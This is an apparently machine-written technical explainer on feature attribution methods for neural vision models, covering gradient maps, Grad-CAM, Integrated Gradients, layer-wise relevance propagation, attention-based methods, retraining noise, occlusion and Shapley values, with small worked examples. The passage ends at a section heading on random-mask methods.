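# Feature attribution for neural vision models: finding which image regions, features and time steps drive the output

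## What does it mean for part of an image to drive a model's output?

Feature attribution techniques explain a single output of a machine-learning model by assigning each part of the input a share in that output. Other names for feature attribution include saliency mapping, pixel attribution and feature relevance. In a vision model, which is a neural network that takes images or video as input, the parts are usually pixels, regions or frames, and the shares usually appear as a coloured overlay on the picture. Engineers use these overlays to look for faults in a network. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) also describes a medical use. When a network predicts a condition from a scan, a doctor could see which part of the scan led to the prediction, and so learn the model's strengths and weaknesses.

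### The model as a function

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels becomes 10,000 numbers, one brightness value per pixel, and a colour image needs three per pixel. An image classifier uses this list to compute a raw score, called a logit, for each class it can recognise, then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. To compute an attribution, we pick a single number to explain, usually the logit of one class, and treat the network as a function f that takes the pixel values x = (x₁, …, x_d) and returns that number. Probabilities are awkward to explain because the probability of "dog" rises when the logit for "cat" falls, even if the dog logit has not changed.

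A feature is whatever receives credit for the output, such as a pixel, a patch of neighbouring pixels, a video frame, or a unit inside the network. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn against directly comparing scores for pixels with scores for regions without knowing how the pixels make up the regions.

An attribution is a list of numbers, one per feature, that measure how much each feature contributed to the chosen output. A positive number means that the feature raised the output's score, and a negative number means that it lowered it. These numbers can be drawn over the image as a heat map. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual colouring, in which red marks features that raise the score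 and blue marks features that lower it. Researchers often drop the signs, clip extreme values or smooth neighbouring pixels together before colouring the map, so the same attribution can produce heat maps that look quite different.

Many methods start from the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when each input value changes slightly. If the gradient at some pixel is 0.2, raising that pixel by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.002. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the gradient for all pixels in one backward pass through the network.

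Other methods compare the image with a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of information. Sundararajan, Taly and colleagues justify the comparison by how people ordinarily assign blame. When people say that something caused an outcome, they have in mind what would have happened without it. For object recognition, they propose an all-black image, on which the model's score is close to zero. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) leave the choice of baseline to the user and suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits on a black background, they use black to match the background.

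Completeness is the property that the attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′), the model's output for the image minus its output for the baseline x′. If the dog logit is 9 for a photograph and 1 for a black baseline image, the attributions of a complete method add up to 8. Sarpong and Commey call completeness the closest thing the field has to a universal target. It doesn't determine how the total is divided among the parts of the image.

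### Four questions that are easy to confuse

People who say that a region drove a model's output may be answering any of four questions: how the score changes if the region changes slightly, how it changes if the region is removed, how the score divides among all the regions, or where a person would look.

Ancona and colleagues distinguish the effect of a small change in an input from that input's share of the output. In their example, a model predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, as C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar in the second investment adds nearly ten times as much as one in the first. But if the person has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 dollars of the final capital and the second for only 10,000. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures the effect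 of an extra dollar, while the shares measure how much each investment contributed to the total. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) draws the same distinction and recommends that researchers compare methods of the two kinds separately.

In the investment model, removal and division give the same answer. Without the first investment, the person loses exactly 105,000 dollars. The two agree because the model is linear, a weighted sum in which no term affects any other. Sarpong and Commey use a nonlinear model, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂, at the input (1, 1), where the score is 1. Removing either feature by setting it to zero lowers the score to 0, so the two losses add up to 2, twice the original score. The features interact, meaning that their joint effect is not the sum of their separate effects. Dividing the score between them needs some further rule. An equal split is a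 natural choice, but (1, 0) also satisfies completeness.

Where a person would look in an image is a separate question from what drives the model's output. The two are easy to confuse because "saliency map" is used for both. In the study of human vision, it means a map of where people's eyes go first, based on eye-tracking data, while in feature attribution it means a heat map meant to show what a model relies on. An attribution is faithful to the degree that it identifies what the model relies on, regardless of where a person would look. Ancona and colleagues point out that judging heat maps by eye introduces bias, because people favour methods whose maps match their expectations and may reject one that follows the network more closely.

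A model may use parts of an image that a person would not expect. When Sundararajan and colleagues attributed an object-recognition network's output for a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, their method credited pixels on the leaf as well as the insect. That may be accurate, since an object's surroundings can carry information about what it is. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, describes a network that labelled a photograph of a dog beside a book "greyhound", with a probability of 35%. Two methods highlighted the dog and some areas around the book, and a third highlighted only the area of the book. The third map looks absurd, but the network may really have used the book, and nobody has correct attributions for that photograph to check whether the method failed.

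An attribution also describes only the model. If a heat map marks a shadow on a lung scan, it shows at best that the network's score depended on those pixels. Blacking out the pixels and running the network again is a real experiment, but it tests only the network. Whether the shadow is related to the disease is a medical question, and the network may have learned a regularity that holds only in its training data. Sarpong and Commey collect claims from published applied work that treat attributions as evidence about the world, for instance that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon". No standard attribution method supports such a claim without strong extra assumptions about how the data were generated.

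### Two redundant cues

A very small model is enough to show how a correct gradient can mislead. Imagine a dog detector that responds to two cues, the ears and the tail, and for which either one is sufficient. Let x₁ and x₂ be the strengths of the two cues, each between 0 and 1, and let the score be

f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1).

The photograph shows both cues clearly, so the input is (1, 1). The baseline, an image with neither cue, is (0, 0). The score is 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline. The function has no other inputs, so the two cues together produce the whole score.

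The gradient at (1, 1) is nevertheless (0, 0), because the sum x₁ + x₂ is 2 there, well past the point where the score stops rising. Lowering either cue from 1 to 0.99 reduces the sum to 1.99, which still gives a score of 1. At (0.2, 0.3), where the evidence is weaker, the score is 0.5 and a small increase in either cue raises it by the same amount, so the gradient is (1, 1). An attribution that used only the gradient would therefore assign the ears and the tail 1 each in a poor photograph and 0 each in a good one.

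Shrikumar and colleagues drew this example as a network with one hidden unit, a ReLU, which passes positive values on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The unit computes h = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), and the output is 1 − h. At (1, 1), 1 − x₁ − x₂ is −1, so the unit returns zero and keeps returning zero under any small change to the input. Researchers call this saturation. The gradient there is zero, which correctly describes the effect of small changes. It can't be read as a division of the score between the inputs, though, because its entries sum to 0 and completeness requires them to sum to 1.

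### Deletion and insertion tests

No one knows the correct attribution for a real photograph, so researchers often test an attribution by changing pixels in the order it ranks them and measuring the effect on the model's score. *RISE* (2018), which also proposed an attribution method based on randomly masked images, introduced the two most widely used tests. The deletion test sets pixels to zero in batches, starting with the highest attributions, and records the model's score after each batch until the image is empty. The result is the area under the curve of score against fraction of pixels removed. A small area means the score fell early, so the model relied on the top-ranked pixels. The insertion test restores pixels to a blank or blurred image, again starting with the highest attributions, and a large area is good.

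The score can be any number that suits the model. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) applies the tests to networks that draw boxes around objects, where the score is the similarity between the original detection and what the network finds in the damaged image. The two tests are closely related. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) notes that inserting the k most important pixels produces the same image as deleting all the others, if the same blank values fill the gaps. These blanks cause a problem for both tests, because a half-erased photograph is unlike anything in the model's training data.

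### Three families of method and five choices

The methods fall into three families, grouped by how they obtain their numbers. Gradient methods run backwards through the network and use rates of change. Hiding methods cover, blur or replace parts of the input and record how the output changes. Noise methods add random disturbances to the pixels or to values inside the network. Any deliberate change of this kind, made to see how the output responds, is called a perturbation. The families overlap. For example, SmoothGrad, the best-known noise method, adds noise to many copies of an image and averages their gradient maps, so Sarpong and Commey class it as a gradient method.

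Their own survey lists five mathematical choices, often hidden from the user, that underlie attribution methods across the families.

| Choice | What it settles | Examples for images |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What it means for a feature to be absent | Black pixels; pixels from other photographs; a plausible filling-in |
| Reference | The point of comparison for the input | A black, blurred or average image |
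| Path | The route from the reference to the input | Fading in from black; sharpening from a blur |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby | Grey squares; random masks |
| Conservation rule | What quantity passes back through the network | The score; its difference from the baseline score |

A value function takes a set of features that count as present and returns a score for that set alone. A network needs a complete image as input, so the missing pixels must be filled in. They can be drawn at random from other images, or only from images that agree with the visible part. The two methods give the same scores only if the features are statistically independent, which neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not. Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all possible sets of other features, depend heavily on which method is used.

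For the product model x₁·x₂ at input (1, 1), the attributions depend on the baseline and the path. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients from the baseline to the input, normally along a straight line. With baseline (0, 0), it gives each feature ½. With baseline (1, 0), it gives (0, 1), because only the second feature differs from the baseline. Keeping the baseline at (0, 0) but raising x₁ all the way before x₂ also gives (0, 1), because x₂ is still zero while x₁ rises, so the score does not change. All three attributions satisfy completeness, and the model and its output are the same in each case.

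Hiding methods depend on a chosen perturbation distribution, which sets how large the grey squares are or how much of the image each random mask covers. The conservation rule applies to methods that start with a quantity at the output and pass it back layer by layer, with each unit dividing what it receives among its inputs. That quantity is the score in layer-wise relevance propagation, and the difference between the score and the baseline score in Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT.

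Few methods involve all five choices, and some make a choice implicitly. For example, Shrikumar and colleagues show that multiplying the gradient by the pixel values amounts to comparing the image with a baseline of zeros, even though the method doesn't mention one. The plain gradient has no baseline. They count that as a limitation, because the gradient describes the function only at a single point and not over the range of values between that point and any other.

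These choices partly explain why methods disagree so much. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that such a disagreement is evidence about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, a baseline, a path and a perturbation distribution. This seems right, and it resolves many apparent conflicts, but it is little help to someone who has two heat maps of one photograph and no record of how either was made. In that case, they suggest first checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then comparing the value functions and baselines and measuring how much error each method's approximations introduce. If everything matches and the maps still differ, the methods substantively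 disagree.

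## What do gradients show about which pixels matter?

The gradient of a logit with respect to the pixels was one of the first attributions computed for deep networks. It takes one backward pass and requires no modification to the network. Most later gradient methods keep the backward pass but change where it stops or which images it runs on. Each change corrects a fault in an earlier method but usually requires the user to make a new choice.

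### Gradient maps and gradient times input

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts with a linear model, in which the score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, S(I) = w·I + b. Here I is the image, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. The size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is nonlinear, but very close to a particular image I₀ its score is also approximately w·I + b, where w is now the gradient of S at I₀. This approximation is a first-order Taylor expansion, and it assumes that the network is locally linear.

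The heat map shows the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel. A colour pixel has three gradients, one per channel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value. Since they dropped the signs, a pixel that would raise the score when brightened looks the same as one that would lower it.

"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" uses the gradient map to locate objects, on the expectation that pixels with large gradients lie on the object. A segmentation program estimates the object's colours from the pixels in the brightest 5% of the map and fills in the rest of the object. The method then draws a box around the result. The segmentation is needed because the map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object. In a 2013 localisation competition, the method had an error rate of 46.4%, counting an image as correct if any of five guesses was right. The winner, which had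 learned from labelled boxes, had 29.9%. The method did well for a network trained only on class names, but the error rate measures how well the map finds objects, not how faithful it is to the network.

A gradient measures how fast the score changes with each pixel, so it must be converted into a share of the score to satisfy completeness. The simplest way is to multiply each gradient by the pixel's value, which is called gradient times input. In the investment model from the previous section, this turns the rates (1.05, 10) into the correct shares of 105,000 and 10,000 dollars. However, Sarpong and Commey note that the method is complete only for linear models. For the dog detector with two redundant cues, f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1), it works at (0.2, 0.3), where the attributions are 0.2 and 0.3 and sum to the score of 0.5. At (1, 1), the gradient is zero, so both attributions are zero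 even though the score is 1.

### Grad-CAM

Pixel gradients also depend surprisingly little on which class they are supposed to explain. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, showed this with a photograph of a cat and a dog. They used guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals at every ReLU on the way back and so produces sharper pictures. Its maps for "cat" and "dog" were almost identical. (The variant later did badly in tests that randomise a network's weights.)

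Their solution was to stop the backward pass before it reached the pixels. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter responded at each position. Filters in the last convolutional layer tend to respond to parts of objects, and their feature maps preserve the rough positions of those parts, which later layers usually lose.

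Grad-CAM first gives each feature map Aᵏ a weight for the chosen class, by averaging the gradient of the class logit y over all Z positions in the map:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative totals with zero:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose a layer has only two feature maps, one for striped fur and one for floppy ears, with weights of 0.5 and −0.3 for the class "tiger cat". Over the cat, the fur map's value is 4 and the ear map's is 0, so the weighted sum is 2. Over the dog, the values are 0 and 5, so the sum is −1.5, which the ReLU sets to zero. The final map therefore shows only the cat. Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because positions with negative sums probably belong to other classes, and they found that maps without it located objects less well.

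The Grad-CAM map is coarse because the last convolutional layer in the networks tested had only a 14 by 14 grid, which was enlarged to the size of the photograph. Multiplying the enlarged map by the guided backpropagation map recovered fine detail, showing the cat's stripes as well as its position. An earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), produced similar maps, but only for networks with a particular final layer, so other networks had to be modified and retrained. Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM on networks with that layer and also works on ordinary ones.

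Grad-CAM averages the gradient over positions, which can lose information. For example, if a feature map has two positions with values 3 and 1, and the network's score is the first minus the second, then the score is 2 and the gradients are 1 and −1. The gradients average to zero, so Grad-CAM gives the map no weight and highlights nothing. Sarpong and Commey describe a later correction, HiResCAM, which skips the averaging and multiplies each value by its own gradient. In this example it gives 3 and −1, which sum to the score.

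Saturation also remains a problem. If the ears and tail in the dog detector example were two feature maps, and the layers above computed their capped sum, both weights would be zero in a clear photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues call αₖ a partial linearisation of the network above the chosen layer, and this linear approximation fails for the same reason as the one at the pixels.

### Integrated Gradients

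The gradient of a model's dog score can be close to zero at a clear photograph of a dog because the score has already stopped rising. The score must have risen somewhere between a blank image and the photograph, so Integrated Gradients (Sundararajan and colleagues) adds up the gradients at images along the path between the two.

Let x′ be the baseline and x the image. The straight line between them is

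γ(α) = x′ + α(x − x′), for α from 0 to 1.

With a black baseline, moving along this line fades the photograph in from black. Write g(α) = f(γ(α)) for the model's output at each stage. By the chain rule, the rate at which the output changes is the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's gradient times the speed at which that pixel is changing:

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the gradient taken at γ(α).

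Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). Integrating the right side gives one term per pixel, and that term is the pixel's attribution:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(α)) dα

Each attribution is one part of an integral that equals the difference in output, so the attributions add up to that difference. Completeness therefore holds for any network that is differentiable almost everywhere along the line, however nonlinear.

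For the two-cue detector, the score at each point (α, α) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is min(2α, 1). Until α reaches ½, raising either cue raises the score by the same amount, so the gradient is (1, 1). After that the score stays at 1 and the gradient is (0, 0). Each integral is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. Each cue changes by 1, so each gets an attribution of 0.5. The attributions sum to 1, which is the total change in the score.

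Real networks behave much the same way. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plotted the output of the image classifier Inception V4 as photographs faded in. The score for the correct class rose early and then flattened, so most of the attribution came from dim versions of the image.

A program approximates the integral by averaging gradients at evenly spaced points. Four points are enough for the detector, since the gradient is 1 at α = 1/8 and 3/8 and 0 at 5/8 and 7/8, which gives an average of 0.5. With a zero baseline, using the gradient only at the finished image is the same as gradient times input. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral. If the attributions do not add up to the change in output, as completeness requires, the program needs more points.

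They applied the method to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The attributions fell on a few spots that looked like lesions, with positive values around the edges and negative ones inside. They concluded that the network focused on the boundary, but the signs are harder to interpret than this suggests. With a black baseline, no pixel gets darker along the line from the baseline to the image, so a negative attribution means that brightening the pixel lowered the score on average. A network that treated a lesion's dark interior as evidence of disease could therefore also produce negative values there.

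### How the baseline and the path change the result

If a pixel is the same colour as the baseline, the factor (xᵢ − xᵢ′) is zero, and the pixel receives no credit whatever its gradient. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a killer whale whose black skin received no credit with a black baseline. With a white baseline, the black skin could receive credit, but the white patches could not.

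The same article compares this with a medical model in which one feature is blood sugar. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, but Integrated Gradients would give it no importance if the baseline were also zero, which seems a natural choice.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that scores close to zero and contains no signal. The second condition matters because tiny, carefully designed changes to a microscope photograph can bring its "elephant" score to zero. Using that photograph as a baseline would mix microscope features into the explanation of an elephant.

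The alternatives to black have problems of their own:

| Baseline | What it avoids | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The valid image furthest from the photograph | No pixel matches its baseline value | The baseline carries a lot of information about the photograph |
| A blurred copy | Missing information looks natural | Pixels similar to their neighbours barely change, so they get little credit |
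| Random noise | No single colour disappears | Some pixels match the noise by chance |
| An average over many baselines | Chance matches even out | The user must choose the distribution of baselines |

Choosing the distribution in the last row still means choosing what counts as an absent feature. Averaging over baselines makes the maps less arbitrary, but researchers still have to choose the baselines, because the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output for the image and its average output for the baselines.

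The credit each feature gets also depends on the path, as it did for the product model x₁·x₂. In the dog detector, whichever cue is introduced first gets all the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line on grounds of symmetry. If two features are interchangeable in the function, and have equal values in the image and equal values in the baseline, they should get equal credit. The straight line is the only single path that guarantees this.

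Averaging each feature's contribution over all orders of adding the features is also symmetric, but it can give a different answer. Take f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). On the straight line between them, x₁ is always the smaller value, so only x₁ affects the output and gets all the credit. If the features are instead changed from baseline to input one at a time, the output rises only when the second is changed, whichever it is. Averaging the two orders gives ½ each, which is the Shapley value. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call the preference between these answers "somewhat subjective".

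A straight path may also suit photographs poorly, because it passes through dim images unlike anything in the training data, where the gradients can be erratic. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) traced noise in attributions to the path and proposed one that adapts to the network. The attributions are still complete, but Sarpong and Commey note that the adaptive path loses the symmetry guarantee. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) instead sharpened the photograph gradually from a blur, so the user no longer had to specify a baseline. The heavily blurred image effectively serves as the baseline, which is now determined by the choice of path.

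### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Integrated Gradients runs the network many times to deal with saturation, whereas layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses a single backward pass. Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 to attribute image classifications to pixels. It passes the output score, called relevance, back through the layers while keeping its total the same. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) stopped this process partway to measure the relevance of internal parts of a machine-translation network.

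In the basic rule, each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If input i has value xᵢ and reaches unit j with weight wᵢⱼ, its contribution is zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ, and

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ.

A unit with relevance 6 and contributions of 2 and 1 from its inputs passes back 4 and 2. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that an activation function such as a ReLU passes back the relevance it receives unchanged. The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.9, a unit with relevance 1 would pass back 30 and −29. A common variant prevents this by adding a small number ε to the denominator, but it loses a little relevance.

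However, the result can depend on how the network computes its output as well as on the output itself. For example, we can build the two-cue detector as 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) or as max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). Both formulas give the same score for cue strengths between 0 and 1. At (1, 1), the hidden unit in the first version is zero and the whole score comes from the constant 1, so with the ε variant neither the hidden unit nor the cues receive any relevance. In the second version, the hidden units contribute 2 and −1. The first passes back 1 to each cue and the second passes back −0.5, so each cue ends up with 0.5.

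Sundararajan and colleagues call the missing property implementation invariance, meaning that two networks with the same output for every input should receive the same attributions. They gave a similar counterexample for both LRP and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit with its value at the baseline. Ordinary gradients have this property because they obey the chain rule, but the finite differences and ratios used by LRP and DeepLIFT do not. Sarpong and Commey list LRP as invariant for particular kinds of network under standard rules. That seems too generous, because the detector is an ordinary ReLU network and the basic rule is a standard one.

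How serious this is depends on what the attribution is for. Someone explaining a score may reasonably object if an irrelevant detail of the network changes the explanation, but someone studying the network's internal computation may want a method that distinguishes the two versions.

### Attention weights and AttnLRP

Many recent vision models are transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each as a list of numbers, called a token. In each attention layer, every token receives information from the others through a weighted sum of the tokens' "value" vectors. The network computes these weights, which sum to one. The final prediction comes from a special class token, which collects information from the whole image.

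A heat map of the class token's attention weights is not an attribution, for several reasons. A weight sets how much of a patch's value vector the class token takes in, but that vector may have no effect on the logit in question. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't represent evidence against a class, and they are the same whether we are explaining "elephant" or "zebra". Information also reaches the output by other routes, such as the connections that carry each token past the attention layer. Sundararajan and colleagues made this point in 2017 about an older kind of network with attention. Sarpong and Commey also cite experiments in which quite different attention weights produced nearly the same prediction. Other researchers replied that attention can still be one plausible explanation, though not the only one. This is a reasonable defence of looking at attention, but it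 doesn't make the weights shares of a logit.

Attention rollout, a popular refinement, multiplies the attention weights through successive layers to trace information back to the patches. It includes the connections that bypass attention but still leaves out the value vectors and the class being predicted.

Relevance propagation could in principle cover the whole network, but its basic rule assumes that the weights are fixed. In attention, the weight and the value it multiplies both depend on the image. Suppose the two factors are 3 and 2, so their product is 6. Gradient times input assigns 6 to each factor, for a total of 12, which doubles the relevance. A rule that conserves the total has to divide the 6 between them.

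Transformers also contain normalisation layers, which rescale each token by its own spread. Doubling all the inputs to such a layer barely changes its output, so gradient-times-input attributions sum to roughly zero and the relevance is lost. Treating the divisor as a constant makes the layer linear and preserves the relevance.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* reports that early versions of LRP for transformers applied its rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the feed-forward blocks between them. In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues published AttnLRP, which supplied rules suited to attention. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which uses a closely related version on forecasting models, describes the method as a single backward pass with small local changes at the nonlinear, attention and normalisation layers. The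 attribution is the input multiplied by this modified gradient. Computing it takes about as much compute as gradient times input, so it is practical for large models.

### BiCAM and evidence against a class

Grad-CAM's ReLU discards all evidence against the chosen class. In *What Helps—and What Hurts*, Su and Luo (2026) argue that this loses useful information for vision transformers, and propose a method, BiCAM, that keeps it.

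BiCAM combines the attention weights with the two things they lack, the value vectors and the class. In one attention layer, let aⱼ be the class token's attention to patch j, vⱼ the patch's value vector, and g the gradient of the class logit with respect to what the class token collected. The patch's attribution is

aⱼ · (vⱼ · g).

The sign of the bracket shows whether the patch's information raises or lowers the logit. If a patch has an attention weight of 0.6 and the bracket is −2, its attribution is −1.2. An attention map would have shown this patch as one of the most important, without showing that it counted against the class.

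Each transformer layer has several attention heads, each with its own weights and values. BiCAM sums the results over heads and over the last two-thirds of the layers, without ever clipping negative values. In Su and Luo's example photograph of an elephant and a zebra, a query for "tusker" produces positive attributions on the elephant and negative ones on the zebra, and a query for "zebra" reverses the signs.

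Su and Luo explain that the negative values indicate directions in which a very small change would lower the score, but don't predict what would happen without the patch. Removing a zebra marked in blue may therefore make little difference to the elephant score. Noise in the gradients also carries over into the method's results.

Some of its settings seem better suited to finding objects than to describing the network. Su and Luo chose to use eight of the twelve layers, which matched the outlines of objects best in tests on one set of photographs, with an overlap score of 0.370 against 0.284 for all twelve. But using all twelve gave a slightly better result, 0.475 against 0.463, when they removed patches in order of attribution and measured the model's accuracy.

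Su and Luo also use the ratio of positive to negative attribution to detect adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make the network give a wrong output. Three kinds of attack raised the ratio. But the detection score is the change in the ratio from the unaltered copy of the image, which a detector in use would not normally have. They also did not test attackers who knew about the check.

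### Maps change when the network is retrained

Every method so far starts from a network that is already trained. Training begins with random weights and uses the examples in random order, so training again produces a different network, often with almost the same accuracy. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, examined whether these networks also produce nearly the same heat maps.

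Woerl and colleagues trained 30 copies of ResNet18, a common convolutional network, on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. The copies differed only in their random choices, and their accuracy ranged from 87.4% to 89.1%. For each photograph, they averaged the 30 networks' maps and measured how far individual maps strayed from that average. They then divided the overall size of the average by the overall size of the variation. A ratio below 1 means that the variation is larger than what the networks have in common.

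For plain gradients the ratio was 0.59, so the noise was about 70% larger than the signal. In one photograph of a golf ball, chosen to show the problem, the area highlighted by a single network had almost no overlap with the average. They repeated the measurement for other methods and two more networks:

| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
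| Integrated Gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| SHAP (estimated Shapley values) | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

SmoothGrad, the noise method, also stayed below 1. Only Grad-CAM exceeded 1, and even its last-layer maps fell to 0.82 for one network on a second dataset of smaller images. Grad-CAM may do better partly because its coarse maps have less detail to vary.

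Further experiments linked the noise to nonlinearity. Simple linear networks gave by far the most stable gradients, and adding ReLUs lowered the ratio sharply. Gradients were noisier in deeper networks and less noisy in wider ones. Starting every copy from the same weights raised the ratio only somewhat, from 0.69 to 0.83 in one comparison, so the random order of training also contributes to the noise.

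Averaging the maps of independently trained networks reduces the noise in proportion to the square root of the number of networks. Using 30 networks improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about 5.5, and using 50 improves it by a factor of about 7, enough to bring every method in the study above 1. This requires training the network dozens of times.

The individual maps may still be accurate. Two networks can reach the same answer from different parts of a photograph, and a faithful method should then produce different maps. Woerl and colleagues suggest that this may be why SHAP, which has a strong theoretical basis, varied the most. They were concerned about researchers who train a classifier on, say, tissue samples and treat its heat map as a discovery about the disease. A map from a single network is weak evidence for that purpose. An average across networks is better, but it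 still depends on the architecture and training settings.

The average is less useful to an engineer who needs to know why one network failed, because it shows what many networks have in common and may leave out the feature that caused the failure. The study also covered only small datasets and convolutional networks, and left vision transformers to later work.

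## What does hiding parts of the image show?

Most hiding methods need no access to the network's internals, so they also work on models that users can only query. They differ in which parts they hide together, what they replace those parts with, and how they turn the resulting scores into attributions.

### Occlusion with a sliding patch

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used occlusion to test whether an image classifier locates the object or relies on its surroundings. The method moves a grey square across the photograph and records the classifier's output at each position. If the score for "dog" drops sharply when the square covers the dog but barely changes when it covers the grass, the classifier depends on the dog.

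*Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) writes this out as an algorithm. Let p be the score for the intact image and p_M the score with patch M hidden. Every pixel in the patch receives the fraction of the score that was lost,

1 − p_M / p.

If hiding a patch lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.2, each pixel in the patch receives 0.75, which is the drop divided by the original probability. The algorithm adds up these amounts over all patches and divides the map by its total. For video, *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (2022) moves the mask along with the object from frame to frame.

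Occlusion fails on the two-cue dog detector, f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1). Hiding the ears leaves the score at min(0 + 1, 1) = 1, and hiding the tail also leaves it at 1. Occlusion therefore gives both cues zero attribution, as the gradient did, even though each cue is now removed completely. A square big enough to cover both cues would bring the score to 0, but it would also cover most of the dog. The product model x₁·x₂ has the opposite problem, because its two losses add up to twice the score. Hiding one part at a time measures what that part adds when everything else is visible, which may be very different from what it adds on its own.

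### Shapley values

When we add the detector's two cues to the blank baseline one at a time, the first gets the whole point and the second gets nothing. We have no reason to prefer either order, so we can average the results from both, which gives each cue 0.5.

This average is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides the joint gains of a group of players. Let v(S) be the score when only the features in the set S are visible. With n features there are n! orders, and in |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! of them feature i arrives just after exactly the features in S. Averaging its contribution over all orders therefore gives

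φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. For the ears, S is either empty or contains only the tail, and both sets have weight ½. The result is ½·(1 − 0) + ½·(1 − 1) = 0.5.

According to *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023), the Shapley value is the only attribution method with these four properties: its attributions are complete; interchangeable features get equal credit; a feature that never affects the output gets none; and when two models are added together, so are their attributions. The method still requires a choice, because v(S) depends on whether the gaps are filled from all images or only from those that agree with the visible part. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that some software uses all images by default because the other version is difficult to estimate.

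A dog detector might use only the ears, in a dataset where ears and tails always appear together. If we average its output over images that match the visible part, a visible tail implies ears, so the tail gets half the credit even though the detector ignores it. If we average over all images, the tail correctly gets no credit, but we have to run the detector on dogs with a tail and no ears, which the dataset doesn't contain.

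For a linear model, averaging over all inputs gives feature i the attribution βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is its weight and μᵢ its average value. This is the gradient multiplied by the feature's difference from an average baseline, so gradient methods and hiding methods agree on linear models.

The number of images needed for the exact calculation doubles with every added feature, because n features form 2ⁿ sets. Two cues need four images and ten regions need 1,024. A 7 by 7 grid of patches needs about 563 trillion, which would take nearly 18,000 years at a thousand images per second. Practical methods therefore estimate the values from a sample of sets. The best known is SHAP. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presented it as a common framework for several existing attribution methods, including LIME, which SHAP's general-purpose version adapts.

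### Random masks: LIME and RISE

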